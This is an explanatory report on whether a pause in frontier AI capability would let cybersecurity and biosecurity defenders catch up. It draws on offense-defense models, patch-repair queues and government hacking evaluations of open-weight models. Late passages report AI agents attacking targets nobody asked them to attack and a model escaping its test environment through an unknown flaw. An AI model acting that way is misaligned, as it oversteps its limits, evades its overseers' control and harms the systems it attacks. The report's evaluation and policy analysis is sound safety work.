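# Would a freeze in AI capability let defenders catch up? Evidence from cybersecurity and biosecurity

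## What would a capability freeze stop, and what would continue?

A capability freeze is a period in which the most capable AI models stop improving, by agreement, by law or because progress stalls, while people keep using existing models. A freeze would affect both the people who attack computers or might deliberately spread disease and the people who try to stop them, because both groups can use the same models. A model that finds mistakes in source code is as useful to a thief as to the company that wrote the code. A model that explains virology can help a vaccine maker and, possibly, someone who wants to start an epidemic.

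### Basic terms

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to what the defender spends to prevent it. A $50 lock favours the owner if a thief needs $1,000 of equipment to open it, but favours the thief if a $5 pick is enough. The idea comes from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that run old software, defines it similarly, as the comparative investment each side needs to win. Other writers use the phrase for the stability of relations between rivals, or for the extent of the damage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews these meanings and concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful. It is more useful to ask whether AI shifts the balance, and in which direction.

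A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do what its owner forbids. For example, an online shop's search box might pass whatever a visitor types straight to the customer database. An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a line of text that makes the shop's database print every customer's address. The fix is a few changed lines of code that make the search box treat all input as plain text. A fix protects only those who install it, and the patch gap is the time between its publication and its installation on a given system. If the shop installs the fix three weeks after publication, anyone who reads the fix during that gap can work out where the flaw was while the shop is still vulnerable.

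A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are closed, so customers can use them only through an interface the developer controls. An open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it, so criminals can use it unobserved, just as a hospital can use it without sending patient data to anyone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this loss of control as permanent because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies.

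The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability to almost anyone, for instance in an open-weight model. Adaptation time is the time from that same first appearance until defenders have protection in place. If a frontier model can first break into a certain make of router in January and an open-weight model can do it in July, the diffusion lag is six months. If owners finish repairing those routers the following January, the adaptation time is twelve months, and for the last six of those months almost anyone could have broken into an unrepaired router.

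In biosecurity, uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. If students with textbooks and a search engine get through four steps of a laboratory procedure, and similar students who also have a chatbot get through six, the uplift is two steps. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful uplift to novices trying to make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research that more than 100 experts helped to produce. In synthesis screening, makers of synthetic DNA or RNA check what customers order and who those customers are. For example, a firm that gets an order for part of the smallpox virus from someone with no laboratory address would hold the order and ask questions. A biological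 design tool is a specialised AI model that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes, as distinct from a general chatbot or agent. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into.

### Three kinds of freeze

A leaders-only freeze matters most for the balance. The companies with the most capable models stop training stronger ones, while everyone else continues until they reach the same level. The freeze lasts only if the followers also stop at that point. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a halt by American companies alone might hold for about a year before someone else trained a more capable model.

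In a worldwide freeze, no developer trains a model stronger than the ones it already has, so open-weight models stay as far behind the frontier as they were when the freeze began. Attackers who want the best closed models have to steal them or bypass their safeguards. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should take a step in this direction by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

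A freeze with access limits also restricts who may use existing models. The access limits work only for closed models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, a security news site, argued that US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could only be a temporary solution, because other companies soon catch up and some publish their weights. The think tank CEPA objects that such restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. This objection is weaker if the limits exempt defenders. Some developers already reserve certain products for vetted organisations, as Bengio and colleagues note, though a small firm or a rural hospital may never be approved.

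The designers of a freeze must also decide whether released or unreleased models set the ceiling, because companies hold models stronger than the ones they sell. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If the ceiling is set at the level of released models, these stronger models stay off the market and attackers do not get to use them. If it is set at the level of unreleased models, companies may still sell them, and publicly available capability keeps rising for some time after the freeze begins.

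A freeze strict enough to forbid work with unreleased models would also deprive defenders of the early warnings that come from testing cryptography with those models. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite early warning as one reason for testing before release, and both have moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### What continues while the frontier stands still

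*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) sorts the influences on the offense-defense balance into six groups: a model's raw capability, who can get access to it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards surround it, and the social setting, which includes regulation. A leaders-only freeze limits the upper end of raw capability, but the other five influences can keep changing.

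During a freeze, developers behind the frontier would continue to train models up to the frozen level, and some would publish the weights. In AISI's latest tests of hacking skill, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Capabilities could also spread through theft. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that attackers steal critical AI software and build on it without needing their own research staff.

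The price of running a model of a given ability would keep falling as engineers made it more efficient and suppliers competed. Factories would keep making chips unless a separate rule stopped them. An attacker who can afford one attempt today could then afford many, and a defender could afford to check more programs. Cheaper computing would also make the freeze harder to maintain. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that limits on capability become less feasible over time because smaller and smaller actors can train advanced systems.

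The tools around a model can improve even if the model itself does not. A harness is software that connects a model to other programs, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after an error. Aspen Digital, reviewing the months since Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, describes open-weight models and their supporting harnesses as approaching parity with closed models. Bengio and colleagues say that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. A rule against new initial training runs would therefore allow much progress to continue. Even a much stricter rule would be hard to enforce against someone who refines a downloaded model on private machines.

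Users would also keep learning. Criminals would find out which jobs they can hand to a model, and security teams would find out which of the model's reports to trust. Attackers probably learn faster now. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI tools lack standard quality assurance methods, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors that need reliability, while attackers face no such constraint. A freeze might narrow this difference, since a power company could finish testing a tool before a newer one replaced it, but that is a guess about how organisations would behave.

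### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that a freeze would let defenders study a fixed threat and remove it. They would run the same model the attackers have on their own software and fix the flaws it finds, until the model was of little use against them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes this work as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they worked. Some responses prevent dangerous uses of a capability that has already spread, others stop those uses from causing initial harm, and others limit the damage afterwards. When AI capabilities advance quickly, a new model can arrive before defenders complete the cycle for the old one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* calls this "adaptation lag".

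Others close to the problem hold similar views. AISI treats the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders. According to CEPA, the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger thinks AI will ultimately benefit defenders more than attackers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants capabilities to advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. But he wants the time mainly for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, which does not repair vulnerable software at, for example, a water company.

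The weaknesses in cryptography fit this expectation fairly well. Replacement standards based on different mathematics already exist, but defenders still have to install them, which they tend to do slowly. Aspen Digital finds that the new models have helped people find more vulnerabilities, and find them faster, but that repairs have not sped up to match.

Some expect the opposite, that a fixed capability will favour attackers as more people gain access to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives two reasons. An attacker on critical infrastructure needs only one overlooked vulnerability, while the defender has to deal with all of them. A cure for an engineered pathogen also takes longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread. Corsi and colleagues similarly argue that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than a comprehensive defence.

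*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) comes closest to describing a freeze. It argues that while models keep improving, well-funded defenders can have better ones than most attackers, and this lead can make up for a balance that otherwise favours attack. When a field approaches a performance ceiling, the lead shrinks, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. In the paper's example, even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. The paper describes a field that runs out of room to improve. A freeze would impose the ceiling from outside, but the lead would shrink in the same way. Defenders with more money could still run more copies of the model, which helps with searching code but does much less for a cure that needs months of trials.

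A plateau also wouldn't remove the existing threat. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) disputes the idea that present safeguards would be sufficient if progress stalled. The paper argues that current models already strain existing defences, particularly when people combine them with tools, and that apparent stagnation in AI has ended in sudden jumps before.

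Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can ever finish their work. If a given model can find only so many flaws in a given program, and the program's owners install the fixes, then each month of a freeze leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find. If programmers add new flaws as fast as others remove old ones, or if nobody can prepare the protection in advance, then each month mostly adds attackers. The answer may differ between software and biology.

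### December 2026: a fast-moving frontier

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a cyberattack that was autonomous from start to finish, and that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. In April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. By September Amodei had described an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The cryptographic findings came within ten months of the February report.

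No freeze is under way. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. At the end of the month Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary document about internal controls, audits and board oversight.

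The nearest thing to a pause so far is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its current models remain on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Because other research at the company continues, Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

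All the evidence about attackers and defenders therefore comes from a period of fast progress and bears only indirectly on a freeze. Diffusion lags measure how far followers trail a leader that is still advancing. Nobody has measured how long followers would take to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps of April 2026. Figures on repair come from organisations that face new discoveries every few months as new models appear. In a freeze, these organisations might reduce their backlog, or they might feel less pressure to hurry.

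Attack counts are also hard to interpret because, as Bengio and colleagues caution, a rise can reflect better detection as well as more AI assistance. Laboratory tests avoid this problem but leave out much of the defence. AISI's simulated corporate networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model's score there measures its skill at attack but gives little evidence of what a prepared defender could do against it.

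## Who gains when attackers and defenders have the same tool?

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding software vulnerabilities, attackers tend to gain at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) reached this result in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, using a simple model of two sides searching the same software. They wrote years before chatbots could find flaws in code, but they had automated search tools in mind. If they are right, the effect of a freeze depends on whether it comes while attackers are gaining or after defenders have started to gain.

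### Why the advantage shifts as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a tool from economics, to describe a conflict. It has the form E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's investment and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. Investment can mean money or capability, such as the number of tanks or the hours spent searching code. Success can mean the area of territory captured, the number of flaws found or simply a win.

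Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between attack and defense may change with the amounts each side spends. Earlier scholars often treated it as a single ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1, so $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. But a wall along half a border, for example, does little good because an invader can go around it, while a wall along the whole border costs about twice as much and is far more than twice as effective.

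They therefore measure the balance at each level of spending, in two ways. The ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success, S*:

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

The success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does when the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker:

F(D/R*, D)

On both measures, a higher number means an easier attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term "offensive-then-defensive scaling" for cases where the number first rises and then falls as investment grows.

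Their software model counts zero days, which are vulnerabilities that the attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains N vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. The expected number of zero days is then:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

It is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. The "min" terms cap the number either side can find at N, the total number of flaws.

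In a system with 10 vulnerabilities, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days if each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 at five units each, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten. The ratio-for-success also favors the attacker most in the middle. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender who puts in one, 2 against a defender who puts in five, and 10 against a defender who puts in nine.

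When attackers and defenders both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's work hardly hinders the attacker. Security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searching achieves little for this reason. But if both sides search a great deal, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few that only the attacker knows.

To simplify, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' finds are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the period, and that each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything. The formula also treats a vulnerability as harmless once the defender has found it. They say that reasonable changes, such as some overlap between the two sides' finds or diminishing returns to effort, do not change the basic pattern.

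The same pattern appears in a model of a ground invasion. If the defending army is too small to hold the whole front, an invader can mass troops at a weak point and break through. Once the defenders have enough troops to man the whole front densely, the weak points disappear.

Some defences never reach the stage where further spending by both sides favours the defender. In a model of missiles fired at a warship, each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 50% and the ship fires one interceptor per missile, on average 5 missiles out of 10 get through, or 50 out of 100, so the ship does worse as both sides spend more. To reverse this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which is doubtful because they would get in each other's way. Further spending therefore favours defenders only if they can cover every weak point and full cover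 stops the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result gives no reason to expect a later phase that favours defenders in biology.

### What changes if defenders fix only some of what they find

The following illustration uses invented numbers and adds repair to the model. A piece of software has N flaws. Each side independently finds a share p of them, and a share f of what the defender finds is both fixed and installed. The number of flaws the attacker can use is then N·p·(1 − p·f). For N = 1,000:

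| Share each side finds (p) | All finds fixed (f = 1) | 80% fixed (f = 0.8) | Half fixed (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 300 | 375 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 252 | 495 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 206 | 500 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the number of flaws the attacker can use peaks when each side finds half of all flaws. If they fix 80% of what they find, it peaks when each side finds 62.5%, and the attacker still has 200 usable flaws when both sides find everything. If they fix half or less, every improvement in discovery gives the attacker more usable flaws, even though the defender has the same tool.

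Fixing flaws also matters more as discovery improves. If defenders fix all the flaws they find instead of half, the attacker loses only 5 flaws at p = 0.1 but 405 at p = 0.9. An organisation that got by with slow repairs when flaws were hard to find may be in serious trouble once a cheap model can find most of them.

Suppose a freeze begins when p is 0.5 and defenders fix every flaw they find. The freeze holds the attacker's usable flaws at 250, the largest number possible at that rate of fixing, whereas progress to p = 0.9 would have cut the number to 90. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the freeze helps them. It holds the number at 375, when progress to p = 0.9 would have raised it to 495, and it gives them time to fix more.

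It is hard to say which case is closer to reality, because nobody can measure p directly without counting the flaws that remain undiscovered. If repairs have not sped up to match discovery, as Aspen Digital found, then f may have fallen during 2026 while p rose, which would strengthen the case for a freeze. But p would probably keep rising during a freeze. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better search tool as equivalent to more investment, and the reverse also holds, since people can find more flaws with an old model by paying for more runs or building a better harness for it.

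The value of f depends as much on installing the fix as on writing it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run exploits, got into the first real system in under four hours, and broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

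### What changes if both sides find the same flaws

The assumption that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently looks doubtful if both use the same model. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that highly optimised tools might overlap more in what they find than human searchers do. Their analysis shows that more overlap favours the defender, because the defender can fix the flaws that both sides find.

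The illustration can include overlap. Let c be the share of the attacker's finds that the defender has also found, so that the attacker's supply is N·p·(1 − c·f). Take 1,000 flaws and p = 0.5, and suppose defenders fix everything they find. If the two sides search independently, c is 0.5 and the attacker has 250 flaws left, as before. That number falls to 50 if c is 0.9, and to zero if both sides find exactly the same flaws. If defenders fix only half of their finds, the corresponding numbers are 375, 275 and 250. Overlap therefore helps defenders much more when they fix everything they find than when they fix only half.

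Attackers and defenders using the same model would find many of the same flaws. This may be the best reason to think that defenders could use a freeze to fix the flaws attackers could find, since attackers would have no better model and defenders could run theirs first.

But attackers and defenders with the same model do not always find the same vulnerabilities. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an experiment in which Google researchers gave language models standard coding tools and a way to explore and correct themselves. The models' performance on a test of finding vulnerabilities improved by a factor of 20. An attacker with better tools for using the model could therefore find flaws that a defender with the same model misses. Withers also points out that when a tool becomes public, the know-how and tools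 that others build on it may stay private.

Human security researchers often find flaws that more skilled colleagues overlook, and Withers asks whether the same is true of AI models. If a stronger model finds everything that a weaker one can, a defender with a frontier model has little to fear from an attacker with an open-weight one. But if weaker models sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss, defenders would have to search with several models, including the ones criminals prefer. A leaders-only freeze would leave many weaker models in circulation.

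Withers is more pessimistic about whether flaws will ever run out. He considers the number in complex software "effectively inexhaustible" as it is now written, so he expects more powerful tools to keep finding more. This matters less in a freeze, because defenders would only have to remove the flaws that the frozen models can find, a smaller number and perhaps a finite one in practice. How much smaller depends on how much more the models find when they run for longer. Withers notes that some models keep improving their results over hours of running time, so a determined attacker might go on finding flaws with an old model long after a defender had stopped looking.

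### What changes as new code arrives

Programmers add new flaws all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognise that automated search decisively favours defenders only if they can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Two recent models drop the assumption that no new flaws are added, and treat unpatched flaws as a queue.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue, which they join when they appear and leave when defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. Defenders have limited capacity for repair, so as the queue grows, each flaw gets less of their attention, while attackers have more targets to choose from. To represent AI that helps everyone equally, the researchers multiply the rates of arrival, exploitation and repair by the same factor. They find that successful exploits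 can rise by more than that factor.

The queue model closely matched data on more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The time to a fix varied enormously, and the few flaws that stayed open for a very long time kept the backlog high. When Yun and colleagues replayed these data with an algorithm that adjusted the repair effort over time, the average number of open vulnerabilities fell by more than 90% with no increase in the total budget. This was a simulation, and a real team cannot shift its effort so freely. But the result suggests that defenders could gain a lot from better organisation, which they could work on during a freeze without a new AI model.

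Cosandal and colleagues add attackers who attract other attackers, as happens when word of a useful flaw gets around. In their main model, four rates determine the outcome:

- δ, the rate at which defenders discover a given flaw
- μ, the number of flaws they can repair per month
- γ, the number of new flaws per month
- κ, the rate at which the group of attackers working on a flaw grows

The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if discovery outpaces the growth in attackers (δ > κ) and the repair capacity left over after dealing with new flaws does too (μ − γ > κ). Both conditions are necessary, so a wide margin on one does not make up for missing the other. In one numerical example, AI capabilities improved by the same factor on both sides. Repair kept up, but the average became infinite because attackers outgrew discovery.

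In the model, the average number of exploits per flaw grows without limit because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and the number of attackers has no ceiling. No real flaw is exploited infinitely many times. The researchers also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest, which avoids this explosive growth and is probably more realistic for most flaws. The model is useful for showing how sensitive the queue is to spare capacity. Suppose that 100 new flaws arrive each month and a team can repair 110. In this type of queue, a flaw that the team has discovered then takes about three days on average to get through waiting and repair. If capacity drops by 8%, to 101, the average rises tenfold to a month.

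A freeze would not directly limit any of these rates. People would keep using existing models to write software. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicts that AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code that defenders must protect. But developers could use the frozen model to check new code before releasing it. Most of the flaws that attackers could find with that model would then never reach customers, and the team that repairs old software would have a better chance of catching up.

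### What changes if the two sides have different budgets

Attackers and defenders rarely search equally hard. If the attacker finds a share a of the flaws and the defender finds a share d, the number of usable flaws in the illustration becomes N·a·(1 − d·f). Suppose an attacker finds half of the 1,000 flaws and can choose between two possible victims, both of which fix everything they find. A bank that finds 90% of the flaws leaves 50 for the attacker, while a small water company that finds 10% leaves 450.

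The shortage of skilled attackers has so far given small organisations some protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* draws on a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, who found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks and that researchers who did this work stayed relevant for only about three years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI could remove this bottleneck and allow many more attacks. Withers similarly observes that many organisations' security depends more on attackers' limited resources than on strong defences.

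Withers's main concern is the cost of running the best models. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so a defender can use it everywhere, but the most capable AI models need a lot of computing power each time they run. A defender has to pay to search all its software, while an attacker can pay to search one promising part. If a thorough search costs $5,000 per program, a company with 200 programs must spend $1 million, while an attacker can start by searching one program for $5,000.

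A freeze should make this problem less severe. Withers reports that the price of any given level of AI performance has fallen at least tenfold per year since 2020. Defenders do not get the full benefit while the frontier advances, because each new top model is expensive and the older, cheaper ones no longer match what the best-funded attackers use. With no new top model, the company's bill might fall to $100,000 after a year and the attacker's to $500, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. But the company can stop once it has searched everything at a price it can afford, because repeating the search would gain it little. This assumes that longer runs find little more, which Withers gives some reason to doubt.

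Defenders can also share work in ways that attackers mostly cannot. One fix to a widely used program can protect every customer who installs it, and companies can pool information about attacks. Withers notes that attackers often cannot pool what they know because they must work in secret. Sharing helps the water company if it runs the same software as everyone else, but it does much less for an old control system that only a few plants still use.

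### How defenders can slow attackers down

CSET argues that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do, provided that AI can do defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with faster discovery of flaws and new methods of attack. Defenders would have the advantage because they control the systems under attack and can build in delays. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, the longer study behind CSET's brief, lists nine arguments for each side, including this control as one for defenders.

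The delays are often simple. A system can lock an account after several wrong passwords, slow down suspicious connections, or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. Lohn adds that defenders can run powerful AI agents on large servers, whereas an intruder trying to avoid setting off alarms may have to run a small model on the victim's machine or send out only a little data.

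Such measures work even if the attacker has flaws to exploit. If three layers of defence each stop 90% of attempts, independently of one another, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. An AI agent that can make 1,000 attempts then has a 63% chance of getting in, but if the defender's delays limit it to 10 attempts, the chance is about 1%. Attackers who learn from their failures would succeed more often than this. Lohn came to take this problem more seriously. In an op-ed that CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises, he warned that layered defence may break down against adaptive attackers who work at large scale.

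Reliability remains a weak point for defenders. A faulty fix can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent, and Withers cites a flawed CrowdStrike update that caused widespread disruption in July 2024. Lohn wants funders to reward AI developers for dependable work on simple tasks and to pay for methods of installing fixes without shutting systems down. He also recommends more work on provable security, which uses mathematical proof to rule out certain flaws, so that even a more capable model would have none of them to find. But in 2025, only a few small pieces of software and hardware had such proofs.

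Withers also fears attacks that AI carries out from start to finish at machine speed, though in September 2025 he still called an autonomous hacker speculative. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that in the Hugging Face incident of 2026, an AI model escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw, but the company noticed the intruders almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. The episode partly supports both think tanks, since full automation came sooner than Withers's wording suggested and AI also helped to catch the attack.

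The two think tanks hold similar views. Withers writes that the case for AI's benefits to defenders remains strong, and that he gives more space to the dangers because their consequences would be so serious. Both he and Lohn think the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. A freeze would make it easier to meet Lohn's condition that defenders keep pace, but defenders would still have to write fixes and redesign their systems.

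### Does the balance really change that much?

Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology shifts the balance as much as these arguments suggest. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok points out that the death rate from war showed almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite the invention of machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend themselves. An army must hold the land it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own.

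Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that the absence of a trend is interesting but disputes what it means, arguing that deaths in war do not measure the balance. Strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. O'Keefe also notes that the worst wars have become more destructive over time, which matters more than the average to anyone worried about catastrophe.

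Some readers of Tabarrok's essay argued similarly that people put their money and records online only because encryption and other defences were good enough. Had attackers been stronger, there would have been less online to steal, and losses might still have looked modest. A better measure would include what people spend on security and what they avoid doing because it is unsafe. A Belfer Center summary of Rebecca Slayton's work says that the common opposite view, that cyber offence is superior, also lacks a clear definition or measurement of the balance between offence and defence.

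Tabarrok's explanation also applies poorly to some relevant attackers. A ransomware gang has to protect its own computers, but it does not run a hospital or a power grid that others could hold to ransom. O'Keefe makes this argument about a hostile AI, which might not share human weaknesses such as needing breathable air. The argument seems to apply in a weaker form to criminals, and perhaps to a terrorist who does not expect to survive an epidemic.

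The most important objection for a freeze is O'Keefe's argument that a temporary advantage is enough if the attacker can do permanent damage while it lasts. A better defence invented later does not help a society that has already lost a war. *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does. A freeze could prolong the dangerous period if defenders gain in the long term only because models become good enough to find nearly every flaw. But if defenders gain because they eventually repair old systems and learn to use the tools they already have, a freeze would let them do so before attackers get anything better.

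## How soon and how cheaply would attackers get the frozen capability?

Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match the hacking skill of the best closed models, and they usually cost less to run. If the leading companies stopped but other developers continued, attackers would probably wait about that long for an open-weight model at the frozen level. In a worldwide freeze they might wait much longer, but the models they already have would still become cheaper to run.

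### How far open-weight models trail in hacking tests

The estimate of four to seven months comes from the study AISI published in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. The tasks range from ones suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Developers measure and charge for a model's work in tokens, which are fragments of text.

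Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

AISI also ran a longer test, The Last Ones, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking skill. AISI gives this test less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill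 for a step or because it loses track during a long task.

At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, so its low price overstates the saving. AISI's cost comparison on the short tasks is fairer because it includes only tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. The difference between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12, was proportionally much smaller.

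A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, soon followed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and then released the weights, The Decoder reported. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, a model has to write working exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached that level on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20.

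On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so their scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

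The lag depends on which capability attackers need. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An open-weight model completed it about three months later, but only once in ten tries, and it could not build the most serious browser exploits.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to do so. But Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's tasks on real targets. Irregular thinks open-weight models now lack reliability over long operations more than they lack security knowledge.

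### Why the estimates differ

Studies of general ability tend to find shorter lags than studies of hacking. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag rises to six months if catching up requires the open-weight model to have the higher score.

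The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. If so, public test scores overstate how useful these models are to someone with an unfamiliar target.

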